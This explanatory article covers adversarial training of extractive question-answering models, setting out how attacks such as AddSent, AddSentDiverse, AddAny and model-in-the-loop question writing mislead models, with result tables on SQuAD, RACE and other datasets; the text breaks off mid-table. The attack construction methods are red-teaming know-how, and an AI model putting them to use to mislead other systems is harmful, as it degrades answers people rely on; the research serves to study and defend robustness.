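# Training extractive question-answering models on adversarial examples: effects on robustness and the role of the mixing ratio

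## Extractive question answering and how its robustness is measured

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question about it, and answers by selecting a span (an unbroken stretch of words) from the passage. It cannot rephrase the passage or add other words. Search engines use the technique to pull short answers from longer pages, and researchers have used it to test reading comprehension, partly because a selected span is easy to grade.

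Models that do well on this task can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person or a program has built to make a model answer wrongly, although a human reader would still answer correctly. One remedy is to train on such inputs. Studies of this approach have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things and called them all "robustness". Most of the controlled experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used models far smaller than present-day chatbots, which write out their answers instead of marking them in a passage.

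### The task and its main dataset

Training questions usually come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues built from 536 Wikipedia articles (*SQuAD*, 2016). They paid online crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. One passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". A worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity". The passage doesn't state a cause explicitly, so a reader has to infer it from "under". Other answers are longer, such as "within a cloud" for a question about where droplets collide with ice crystals.

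Workers were instructed to use their own words, and the website disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. At least two more people marked an answer to each question set aside for testing, so each of those questions has several acceptable reference answers. Most of the experiments use version 1.1 of the dataset, in which the passage always contains the answer. Version 2.0 adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage. Questions written without trying to fool a model, like those in SQuAD, are called standard data.

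### How a model chooses a span

A passage of 140 words contains nearly 10,000 possible spans. Most models avoid scoring each one from scratch by scoring single positions, once as a possible start of the answer and once as a possible end. The version that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe is the simplest to follow. Their network turns each word i of the passage into a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that depends on the word, on the text around it and on the question. Two further vectors, S for "start" and E for "end", are the same for every passage. The dot product S·Tᵢ is the start score of word i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one over the passage:

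P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

The end probabilities follow the same formula with E in place of S. The model's answer is the span from i to j, where j ≥ i, that maximizes S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ.

Training needs a number that says how wrong the model currently is. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, use the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct start and the correct end, averaged over the N training examples:

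Loss = −(1/N) Σ [ log P(correct start) + log P(correct end) ]

BERT's training maximises the same sum with the sign reversed. Suppose a half-trained model gives the word "gravity" a probability of 0.8 as the start of the answer and 0.5 as the end. Its loss on that question is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.92. If both probabilities rise to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.21. Training lowers this loss through many small changes to the model's parameters.

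The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct position, not on how the model found it. A model that understands the sentence and a model that picks the only noun near words from the question can have the same low loss, as long as the shortcut gives the right span on the training questions. Most of the problems with adversarial training arise because the loss doesn't distinguish between these two models.

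### Pretraining, fine-tuning and four models

Pretraining is a long first round of training on ordinary text, with no questions to answer and no human labels. BERT's pretraining, for example, hides 15% of the word pieces in a text and trains the network to recover them. Fine-tuning is a much shorter second round on labelled examples of the task. For SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues add only the vectors S and E and adjust every parameter of the network, which takes about half an hour on a specialised chip. Training on adversarial examples usually means including them in the fine-tuning data.

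Four models recur in the experiments:

- BiDAF (2016) is a recurrent network of about 2.6 million parameters, which Seo and colleagues trained on the question-answering data directly, with only its word vectors taken from earlier training.
- BERT (2018) is a transformer network pretrained on books and Wikipedia, with 110 million parameters in its base size and 340 million in its large one.
- RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's basic design, but Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, pretrained it for longer and on about ten times as much text.
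- ELECTRA (2020) comes from Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, who pretrained it to spot words that a second network had swapped into a text; its small size has 14 million parameters and its base size 110 million.

On SQuAD, RoBERTa chooses an answer span as BERT does, by predicting its start and end independently. ELECTRA's output layer predicts them jointly.

### Exact match and F1

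Two metrics grade the answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the references. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the fraction of the predicted words that are in the reference, with recall, the fraction of the reference's words that are in the prediction:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

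If a passage reports that the Denver Broncos beat the Panthers and the question is "Who won Super Bowl 50?", the reference answer is "Denver Broncos". A model that selects "Broncos" gets an EM of 0 because the strings differ. Its precision is 1 because the one predicted word is correct, and its recall is 0.5 because that word is only half of the reference, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Selecting "the Denver Broncos" would score 1 on both metrics, and "Panthers" would score 0 on both. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, count "Broncos" as a partial match when they sort a model's errors. It is clearly a different kind of error from naming the losing team, but EM is 0 for both. A drop in EM may mean that a model has started to leave out parts of names, whereas a comparable drop in F1 usually means that it is selecting the wrong answer.

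When a question has several reference answers, the model's answer is scored against each, and the highest F1 is used. Extra references can therefore only raise a score, which makes SQuAD scores from different papers hard to compare. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept only the majority answer for each SQuAD test question, to match their own questions, which have one answer each. They note that this makes their SQuAD scores lower than usual. Comparing models within one paper is safer than comparing absolute scores across papers.

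### Distractor sentences and questions written to defeat a model

Adversarial examples for this task come in two main kinds. One kind leaves the question unchanged but adds to the passage a distractor sentence that resembles the question without answering it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give an example from an article on the Super Bowl. In the passage, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A version of BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then appended one sentence: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence has a different number and a different game, and only its wording resembles an answer to the question. Their method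 for producing such sentences, AddSent, turns a reworded question and a fake answer into a misleading statement. The test set made with it is also called Adversarial SQuAD.

The softmax roughly explains how this works. Because the start probabilities must sum to one, every word of an added sentence competes with the correct start word, and a word surrounded by vocabulary from the question competes strongly. A distractor sentence differs in meaning from a sentence that would answer the question, but the model wrongly treats the two as equivalent, which Jia and Liang call overstability. Adversarial examples for image classifiers exploit the opposite weakness. An attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier wrongly treats the picture as something new.

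They also put the measurement into symbols. Let p be a passage, q a question and a its answer, let f be the model, and let v be the F1 score of the model's answer. Over a test set D,

standard accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

adversarial accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

where the adversary A replaces each example with an altered one. For a distractor sentence s, the altered example is (p + s, q, a). Jia and Liang ask two things of an adversary. A human must still judge the answer correct, and the altered example must stay close to the original. Without the human check, a low score might only mean that the attack had spoiled the question.

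In the other kind of adversarial example, the passage is unchanged and a person writes new questions with a model in the loop, meaning that the model answers each question immediately and the writer tries to make it fail. For the quarterback passage, which also gives Peyton Manning's age as 39, the writer might ask which of the two record-holders was younger. The answer, "John Elway", is still a span of the passage, but no sentence states it, so the model has to compare two ages. Bartolo and colleagues collected 36,000 questions this way, in a dataset now known as AdversarialQA (not to be confused with Adversarial SQuAD). These questions rely more than SQuAD's on paraphrase, background knowledge and combining facts from several places. Some writers ask questions that the organisers don't want. The instructions in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik,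 Kiela and colleagues, 2021) ruled out questions about the passage's structure, but one worker asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Checkers discarded most questions of this kind.

Each distractor example can be compared with the same question without the added sentence, so any change in the answer is due to that sentence. Questions written to fool a model have no such counterpart. If a model does worse on AdversarialQA than on SQuAD, the writers may have found its weak spots, or the questions may just be harder for everyone. However, a program generates the distractor sentences, and they tend to share a pattern that a model can learn in training.

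### Four things "robustness" can mean

Papers on models trained on adversarial examples have reported results from at least four different tests as measures of robustness or generalisation.

| What the test measures | Where the test questions come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same attack | The method that produced the adversarial training examples | Train on AddSent-style distractors, test on AddSent |
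| Accuracy on a changed attack | A variant of that method | Move the distractor, or have people write questions against a different model |
| Accuracy on standard questions (in-distribution accuracy) | The source of the standard training data | Questions held out from SQuAD |
| Accuracy on other datasets (out-of-distribution accuracy) | Different passages, question writers or both | The MRQA datasets |

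The MRQA datasets come from a 2019 competition on machine reading. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 existing English datasets into one extractive format, gave entrants six of them for training and tested on the other twelve. The passages include news stories, film plots, textbook chapters and abstracts of biomedical papers. Only some of the question writers could see the passage. In DuoRC, for instance, one group wrote questions from Wikipedia's summary of a film and another group answered them from IMDb's.

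Which datasets count as unfamiliar depends on the training data. Kaushik and colleagues also test on twelve MRQA datasets, but a different twelve: the six MRQA training sets, including SQuAD, and six of the held-out ones. SQuAD can count as unfamiliar here because their models had not trained on it. Two of the twelve are less clear cases. Natural Questions is the source of their passages, and DROP was itself written by people working against a model, so a gain on DROP may reflect better handling of changed attacks more than of unfamiliar text.

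A gain on one of these tests may not carry over to another, because a model can lower its training loss by learning shortcuts that work only on certain adversarial examples. If every adversarial passage in the training data has its distractor at the end, the model can learn to give low scores to every word of the last sentence without comparing that sentence with the question. This shortcut fails when the distractor moves to the front. A model can also learn to reject particular fake answers. AddSent uses one stock fake answer for each type of answer, so "Jeff Dean" replaces many different people, and a model can lower its loss by never choosing that name. Jia and Liang built a variant, AddSentMod, to detect both shortcuts. It puts the distractor first and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage". Questions written by people have no fixed distractor position or stock answer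 for a model to exploit, though they may still cluster around the weaknesses of the particular model they were written against.

A defence that works on changed attacks can still lower accuracy on standard questions. Many ordinary passages have the answer in their last sentence, so a model that has learned to ignore that sentence can miss the answer. A model that has learned to avoid sentences resembling the question will sometimes reject the right one. Adding adversarially written questions shifts the training mix towards hard questions, and Bartolo and colleagues raise the possibility that a model trained on these will do worse on easy ones, which would limit the practical use of the data. Keeping standard questions in the training set is the natural precaution.

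Accuracy on standard questions is a weak guide to accuracy on other kinds of data. Like the training questions, SQuAD's held-out questions are about encyclopedia passages, have short answers, and were written by people who could see the passage. A model can therefore improve on them by fitting these shared features more closely. It is not obvious that adversarial questions help, because those in AdversarialQA are also about Wikipedia passages and so add variety only to the questions, not to the texts.

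Kaushik and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to learn a classifier that is robust to a change of distribution. Researchers usually assume, often tacitly, that each question has one right answer and that the rule linking inputs to answers is the same everywhere, but neither assumption holds in general. For example, SQuAD's instructions asked for the smallest segment that answers the question. If another dataset's annotators preferred fuller phrases, a model trained on SQuAD could find the right place in the text and still score lower because it followed SQuAD's convention.

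### The adversarial share

The adversarial share is the fraction of training examples that are adversarial. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh label their mixes with the standard part first, so "80-20" means 80% standard and 20% adversarial data. These labels can be approximate. One of their 80-20 training sets held 2,495 adversarial examples and 10,570 from SQuAD, an adversarial share of 19%.

Many studies don't report the share of adversarial examples in their training data, but it can be calculated from their set-ups. Jia and Liang made roughly one distractor example for every original SQuAD question and trained on both, so about half of their training data was adversarial. In one of their set-ups, Kaushik and colleagues added 11,300 adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones, a share of about 33%. Bartolo and colleagues combined 10,000 questions written against a single model with the 87,599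 in SQuAD's training set, a share of about 10%. They also trained models on the adversarial questions alone.

Comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of the share of adversarial examples, because the studies also differ in their models, types of adversarial example and training set sizes. Even within one study, researchers can raise the share by adding adversarial examples, which makes the training set larger, or by substituting them for standard ones, which keeps its size fixed but removes standard questions. If accuracy on standard questions falls after a substitution, the cause may be the new adversarial examples or the loss of standard ones.

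## Training on automatically generated distractor sentences

Distractor sentences are easier to produce as training data than human-written questions, because a program can generate one for almost every question in SQuAD. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried to stop models from just learning the program's fixed patterns, mostly by making the distractors more varied.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

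Jia and Liang illustrate AddSent with a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, whose uncles raised the money in January 1880 for him to leave Gospić and study in Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague". AddSent then works in four steps:

1. It alters the question, so that the finished sentence will not answer the original one. Nouns and adjectives give way to antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Names and numbers give way to their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881". If no word changes, the program gives up and leaves the example as it was.
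2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. Here "Chicago" stands in for "Prague".
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules.
4. Crowdworkers correct the result. Five people each edit the sentence, and three more throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

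The finished distractor is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The rules in step 3 are based only on grammar, so the statements can be absurd. From a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the program produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This does no harm because a distractor only has to resemble the question without answering it. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which a version of BiDAF had failed and found one distractor that arguably did answer the question, because the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic".

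Step 4 can leave up to five approved sentences for a question. AddSent tries each of them on the model and counts only the worst answer. If S is the set of approved sentences, the score on one question is

score = min over s in S of v((p + s, q, a), f)

where v is again the F1 of model f on passage p, question q and answer a. A model gets full credit only if it withstands every version, which also punishes ordinary slips. Someone who misreads 5% of passages at random would make at least one mistake in five attempts about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Jia and Liang saw this effect in people, whose F1 fell from 92.6 on the original passages to 79.5 under AddSent. It fell only to 89.2 under AddOneSent, a variant that adds one approved sentence chosen at random.

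The scoring rule explains much less of the drop in models. A single BiDAF model scored 75.5 on the original passages, 45.7 under AddOneSent and 34.3 under AddSent, so one random distractor caused most of the drop. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans inside the distractor, compared with 27.3% of the new errors that people made.

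### Retraining BiDAF

Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps on the training set because paying people to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. They trained a BiDAF model from scratch on the original examples plus the resulting raw distractor examples. A second BiDAF model, trained on the original data alone, served as the control. Some later researchers instead fine-tuned an already trained model on a few hundred AddSent examples.

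| Test set | F1 after training on SQuAD | F1 after training on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model's score on AddSent was within five points of its score on standard questions, which fell by 0.7 points. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared on AddSentMod, which moves the distractor to the start of the passage and uses different fake answers. AddSentMod was no harder than AddSent for the control model, so the difference must come from what BiDAF learned in retraining. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

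The small loss on standard questions suggests that BiDAF learned a combination of cues rather than to skip every last sentence, which would have made it miss some answers in the half of the training passages that had no distractor. For example, it may have given low scores to a last sentence that also closely resembled the question or contained "Jeff Dean". Bad grammar was probably not the main cue, because people had corrected the distractors in the AddSent test but not those used in training.

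Models easily learn to rely on position, even without adversarial examples. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, fine-tuned BERT on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. This model's F1 on SQuAD's development set was 37.48, against 85.06 for a BERT fine-tuned on equally many questions chosen at random. The first-sentence model scored 85.81 where the answer was in the first sentence and only 12.12 where it wasn't. This is an extreme case, since every training answer was in the first sentence. Shuffling the sentences of each training passage broke the link between position and answer, and raised F1 to 81.90 with the same questions and answers.

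### Varying the position and the fake answers

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, introduced AddSentDiverse, a close counterpart to shuffling for distractors. It modifies AddSent by inserting the distractor at a random place in the passage and drawing the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type as the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Prague", the fake one could be any other place that answers a question in the training set.

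Their model was a BiDAF with an extra attention layer and pretrained word vectors. It ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. They trained it on SQuAD alone, on SQuAD with AddSent distractors, and on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse distractors. Both mixed sets were 20% adversarial, so the adversarial share cannot explain any difference between them. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh later varied that share. All four attacks in the table use AddSent's worst-case scoring.

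| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent (distractor last) | Distractor first | Distractor at random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD + AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The top row shows that the four attacks were about equally hard for a model that had never trained on distractors. AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, and the middle row separates the two effects. Moving the distractor from the end to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and new fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so position was by far the more important cue. After training on AddSentDiverse, the model scored 76 to 77.5 on every variant. On AddSent itself, it scored 2.6 points lower than the AddSent-trained model,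 which could use the shortcut there. That is a small loss for a defence that still works when the distractor moves.

A further experiment changed only where the training distractors went:

| Place of the distractor in training | F1, distractor last | F1, distractor first |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Always last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Always in the middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

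Putting the distractor in the middle did almost as well as random placement, although the middle is also a fixed rule. Wang and Bansal explain this with a simple calculation. A network that reads in both directions can count sentences from the front or from the back. Let X be the distractor's position from the front in the training data and Y its position from the back. In a passage of n sentences, they estimate the probability that the model treats sentence a as the distractor as

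P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a)

The sum can exceed one, so it works better as an index than as a probability. If the distractor always comes last, the index is high for every last sentence and low elsewhere. If the distractor comes in the middle, its position varies with the length of the passage, which spreads the index over several positions.

The calculation also gives testable predictions. SQuAD passages typically have three to seven sentences, so a distractor that is always the sixth sentence is often at or near the end, unlike one that is always the third. The index therefore predicts that the test distractor's position will affect scores more after training with distractors in sixth place, and Wang and Bansal found that it did. With training distractors in sixth place, the model scored 77.73 when the test distractor came last and 64.42 when it came first. With training distractors in third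 place, the scores were 75.47 and 72.79.

Varying the fake answers mattered less. When a model was trained with random placement but a fixed set of fake answers, its score dropped from 77.37 to 73.65 when the test used different ones. When the fake answers were varied in training, the scores were 77.45 and 77.06.

### Adding synonym and antonym features

Training on AddSentDiverse still lowered the model's score on standard questions by 1.2 points, and its score on AddSent remained 6.5 points below its standard score. Wang and Bansal attribute part of this to the word vectors the model takes as input. These vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts. A sentence that swaps one for the other can therefore be hard for the model to distinguish from the original.

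They gave each word two extra features from WordNet. For a word in the passage, one feature indicates whether the question contains a synonym of it, and the other whether the question contains an antonym. For a word in the question, the features indicate whether the passage contains these.

| Model | Training data | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the features | SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 |
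| Without the features | SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With the features | SQuAD | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With the features | SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

On their own the features did little, probably because SQuAD has few sentences that resemble the question but are wrong because of an antonym, so the model did not learn to use them. Combined with adversarial training, they reduced the drop in score on standard questions from 1.16 points to 0.13. This difference of about a point is between single reported scores, so it deserves some caution. The extra two points on AddSent are also less impressive than they look, because AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet and the features give the model access to the same list.

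Distractors did not cause most of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent, since 63.7% were on questions that it also got wrong without a distractor. The model chose a span inside the distractor in only 33.3% of the errors, mainly where AddSent had swapped a name or had accidentally produced a sentence that answered the question.

### Distractors that do not resemble the question

However much the position and the fake answer vary, an AddSentDiverse distractor is still a reworded question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested whether training on such sentences protects a model against other misleading text. Besides AddSent they used four attacks:

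- AddAny, also by Jia and Liang, searches for a string of words that misleads a model, with no regard for grammar, and draws heavily on words from the question.
- AddAnyExtend runs the same search with a wider vocabulary.
- AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence that contains the answer, with the answer deleted.
- AddNegAns turns the answer's sentence into a denial of something else, as when "I like this book" becomes "I do not like this movie".

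They also devised distractors that need no rules about language. Their program holds the model's parameters fixed, inserts a short run of blank positions into the passage, and adjusts the word vectors there to make the model answer wrongly. Each inserted vector is a weighted average of the vectors vⱼ in a small vocabulary,

e′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the weights wᵢⱼ come from a softmax. When the search ends, the program writes down the word with the largest weight at each position. The output is gibberish, such as "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt". The model then trains on passages that contain these strings, and the program looks for new strings that mislead the retrained model, for up to five rounds. BERT's base version produced these F1 scores:

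| Test set | SQuAD only | + AddSentDiverse | + model-generated | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 81.7 |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| AddAnyExtend | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| AddAnsCtx | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| AddNegAns | 69.9 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

Training on AddSentDiverse raised the scores on AddSent and AddAny by more than 30 points but helped much less on the last three attacks, where the average gain across all four models that Liu and colleagues trained was 1.7 points. QANet, the only one of the four without large-scale pretraining, got worse on all three and lost 2.6 points on standard questions. Training on the model-generated strings raised scores on the same three attacks by 4.7 points on average, but it raised BERT's score on AddSent by only 7.3 points. Each kind of training text mostly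 helped against test text that resembled it, and training on both kinds kept most of the benefits of each.

### Searching for the best mix of attacks

If training on one kind of distractor protects only against similar kinds, a natural next step is to train on many. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, used six attacks. The first was AddSentDiverse, and the second inserted several such distractors at once. The third put the correct answer's words in a sentence that doesn't answer the question, and selecting that copy counted as an error. The fourth deleted the sentence containing the answer and added a distractor, making "no answer" the correct response, which SQuAD 2.0 allows. The last two reworded the question or the sentence containing the answer.

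In their first attempt, they took a RoBERTa model already trained on SQuAD 2.0 and fine-tuned it on every original example plus one attacked version of each, choosing the attack at random with equal probability. F1 rose from 45.31 to 79.44 on passages with two distractors. On standard questions it fell from 81.17 to 78.83, a larger loss than in either of the earlier experiments with BiDAF models.

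Maharana and Bansal then let a program choose the mix. They call a set of attacks with a probability for each one a policy. The program proposes a policy, applies it to the training data, trains the model, measures its F1 on a development set, and uses that score as a reward to guide the next proposal. They compared two search methods:

- In AutoAugment, a small recurrent network proposes the policies and learns from the rewards by reinforcement learning. A policy has three parts, and each part combines one of four distractor attacks or none, one of two rewordings or none, and one of six probabilities. That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 options per part and 90³, or 729,000, possible policies.
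- BayesAugment fits a statistical model that predicts F1 from the probabilities, and tries the policy whose F1 could plausibly be highest. It needed about 100 rounds of training, where AutoAugment needed more than 1,000, and used a tenth of the computing resources.

The table gives F1 on held-out test sets. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, and the version of TriviaQA used here pairs trivia questions with web pages.

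| Training data → test data | No attacks | Even mix | AutoAugment | BayesAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 → SQuAD 2.0 | 80.64 | 78.42 | 81.06 | 80.88 |
| NewsQA → NewsQA | 57.02 | 57.21 | 59.09 | 57.63 |
| SQuAD 2.0 → NewsQA | 44.95 | 46.30 | 46.82 | 48.95 |
| SQuAD 2.0 → TriviaQA | 36.01 | 37.83 | 37.88 | 40.99 |
| SQuAD 1.1 → German | 57.56 | 58.27 | not tested | 59.02 |
| SQuAD 1.1 → Russian | 60.81 | 61.87 | not tested | 63.03 |
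| SQuAD 1.1 → Turkish | 40.49 | 41.04 | not tested | 41.95 |

On SQuAD itself, the best policy beat ordinary training by only 0.4 points, so the search helped mainly by avoiding the damage that the even mix had done. The policies suggest that it did this by dropping most of the attacks. BayesAugment could set probabilities for twelve attacks and combinations of attacks. It gave nine of them a probability of zero when its reward was accuracy on SQuAD, but used all twelve when its reward was accuracy on TriviaQA, where F1 rose by five points. A broad mix seems to help more with unfamiliar text than with familiar text, though the policy for NewsQA gained four points with only four of the twelve.

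The results for German, Russian and Turkish are narrower than they appear in the table, because the model reads only English translations. A translation system turns the question and passage into English, and a program maps the model's English answer back onto the original text. The gains of 1.5 to 2.2 points may partly reflect better handling of clumsy translations.

These datasets were arguably not fully unfamiliar. The model never trained on their questions, but the search used their development sets for its rewards, including 10,000 labelled questions from TriviaQA and a few hundred each in Russian and Turkish. Someone with only English Wikipedia questions could not repeat the search. Maharana and Bansal used the same development sets to pick the best saved version of the ordinary model, which makes the comparison fairer, but the search could tune far more. The even mix involved no search,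 so its results better show the effect of the attacks alone. It raised scores on unfamiliar data by about half a point to two points, and the German and Turkish gains were small enough to be due to chance.

A model trained on AddSentDiverse alone was also tested on attacks it had not seen. F1 rose from 45.31 to 76.52 on examples with two distractors, which resemble the training data, and from 43.67 to 45.23 on examples with reworded questions. It fell from 77.75 to 70.91 on examples where the program had deleted the real answer.

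### Mixed attacks on a multiple-choice task

The most direct comparison between one attack and several comes from RACE, a set of English exam questions with four options each. A model for RACE chooses an option instead of marking a span, so the metric is accuracy. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies four attacks to RACE. Its version of AddSent inserts two misleading statements, each built from the question and a wrong option, at random places in the passage. CharSwap swaps neighbouring letters in important words. Distractor extraction replaces the wrong options with phrases from the passage, and distractor generation replaces them with options written by a language model.

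They trained a large RoBERTa on RACE alone, on RACE plus examples of one attack, and on RACE plus examples of all four:

| Training data | Standard RACE | AddSent | CharSwap | Extraction | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE only | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| RACE + AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| RACE + CharSwap | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| RACE + extraction | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
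| RACE + generation | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
| RACE + all four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Training on AddSent or CharSwap improved performance against that attack but slightly reduced it against the other three. Training on either of the two attacks that replace options helped against the other, and training on the extraction attack also helped against AddSent, perhaps because it makes simple text matching less useful. The model trained on all four attacks did well against all of them and lost 2.7 points on standard questions. Its training data also had four times as many adversarial examples, which made up 50% of the data instead of 20%, so variety isn't the only reason for its advantage. But training on more examples of a single attack would probably not have matched the mix, since training on most single attacks helped so little against the others.

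In the table, the mixed model scored 88.0 on passages with misleading sentences and 81.0 on the same passages without them. This is suspicious because misleading sentences shouldn't make a question easier unless the model uses them as clues to which options are wrong. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) reports the same pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A model trained only on attacked examples scored 49.0 on attacked questions and 41.0 on ordinary ones.

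Si and colleagues tested for such a clue by inserting the question, followed by the correct option, into each passage. The model trained on RACE alone scored 95.8. The model trained on AddSent scored 19.7 and the mixed model 11.3, both below the 25 expected from random guessing. In training, an option that appeared in the passage next to the question's wording had nearly always been wrong, so these two models had learned to rule it out. The extracted and generated options themselves often revealed the answer. A RoBERTa model that saw only the four options picked the right one 73.8% of the time with extracted options and 83.7% with generated ones, compared with 39.8% on standard RACE.

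Varied distractors therefore remove a shortcut only if they vary the cue it depends on. Random placement made position useless as a cue, and varied fake answers made stock names useless. Mixing four attacks on RACE left another cue intact, because none of them put the correct option into a sentence that echoed the question. SQuAD is probably less prone to this failure. As Wang and Bansal point out, most of its answers lie in sentences that resemble the question, so a model that rejected all such sentences would lose much more than 1.2 points on standard questions. In RACE the correct option rarely appears word for word in the passage, so rejecting such sentences lowers the standard test score by almost nothing.

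### Distractors and recent language models

Recent work uses much larger models, with whole documents or conversations as distractors. The model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered factual accuracy by 30–40% compared with no documents. Training on question-answer examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. The training and test attacks are roughly the same, because both put irrelevant text around a question.

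Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a more varied training set, with random documents, unrelated chats and misleading passages written by a language model. They tested models on eleven tasks, from answering questions to using software tools. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data made the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B worse. Its average score with misleading passages in the input fell from 24.6 to 16.7, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model losing skills it had before. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the score to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. Fine-tuning improved a second model, with eight billion parameters, from 6.3 to 14.7 on inputs with misleading passages, but made it worse on those with random documents and unrelated chats.

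## Training on questions people wrote to defeat a model

People can vary an attack more freely than a program that generates distractor sentences can, and they can react to the answer a model has just given. To build AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions to defeat three models of increasing strength, so their results also show how much the choice of model matters.

### Collecting AdversarialQA

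The procedure follows SQuAD's, with a model added:

1. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, reads a SQuAD passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model reads the same passage and question and selects its own answer.
3. The website computes the F1 score between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try another question.
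4. Otherwise the worker wins, and the question goes on to further checks.

Two people often mark slightly different spans for the same answer, and the threshold allows for this. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model selects "New York City", F1 is 0.8 and the model wins. Under an exact-match rule, the worker could have won just by leaving out a word. But if a worker highlights one word and the model selects a six-word phrase containing it, F1 is 0.29, so the model loses even though it found the right part of the passage. Kaushik and colleagues later used the same threshold.

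The three models were BiDAF and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. Workers wrote 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions for tuning and 1,000 test questions against each model. The "BiDAF set", "BERT set" and "RoBERTa set" below are the questions written against the named model.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
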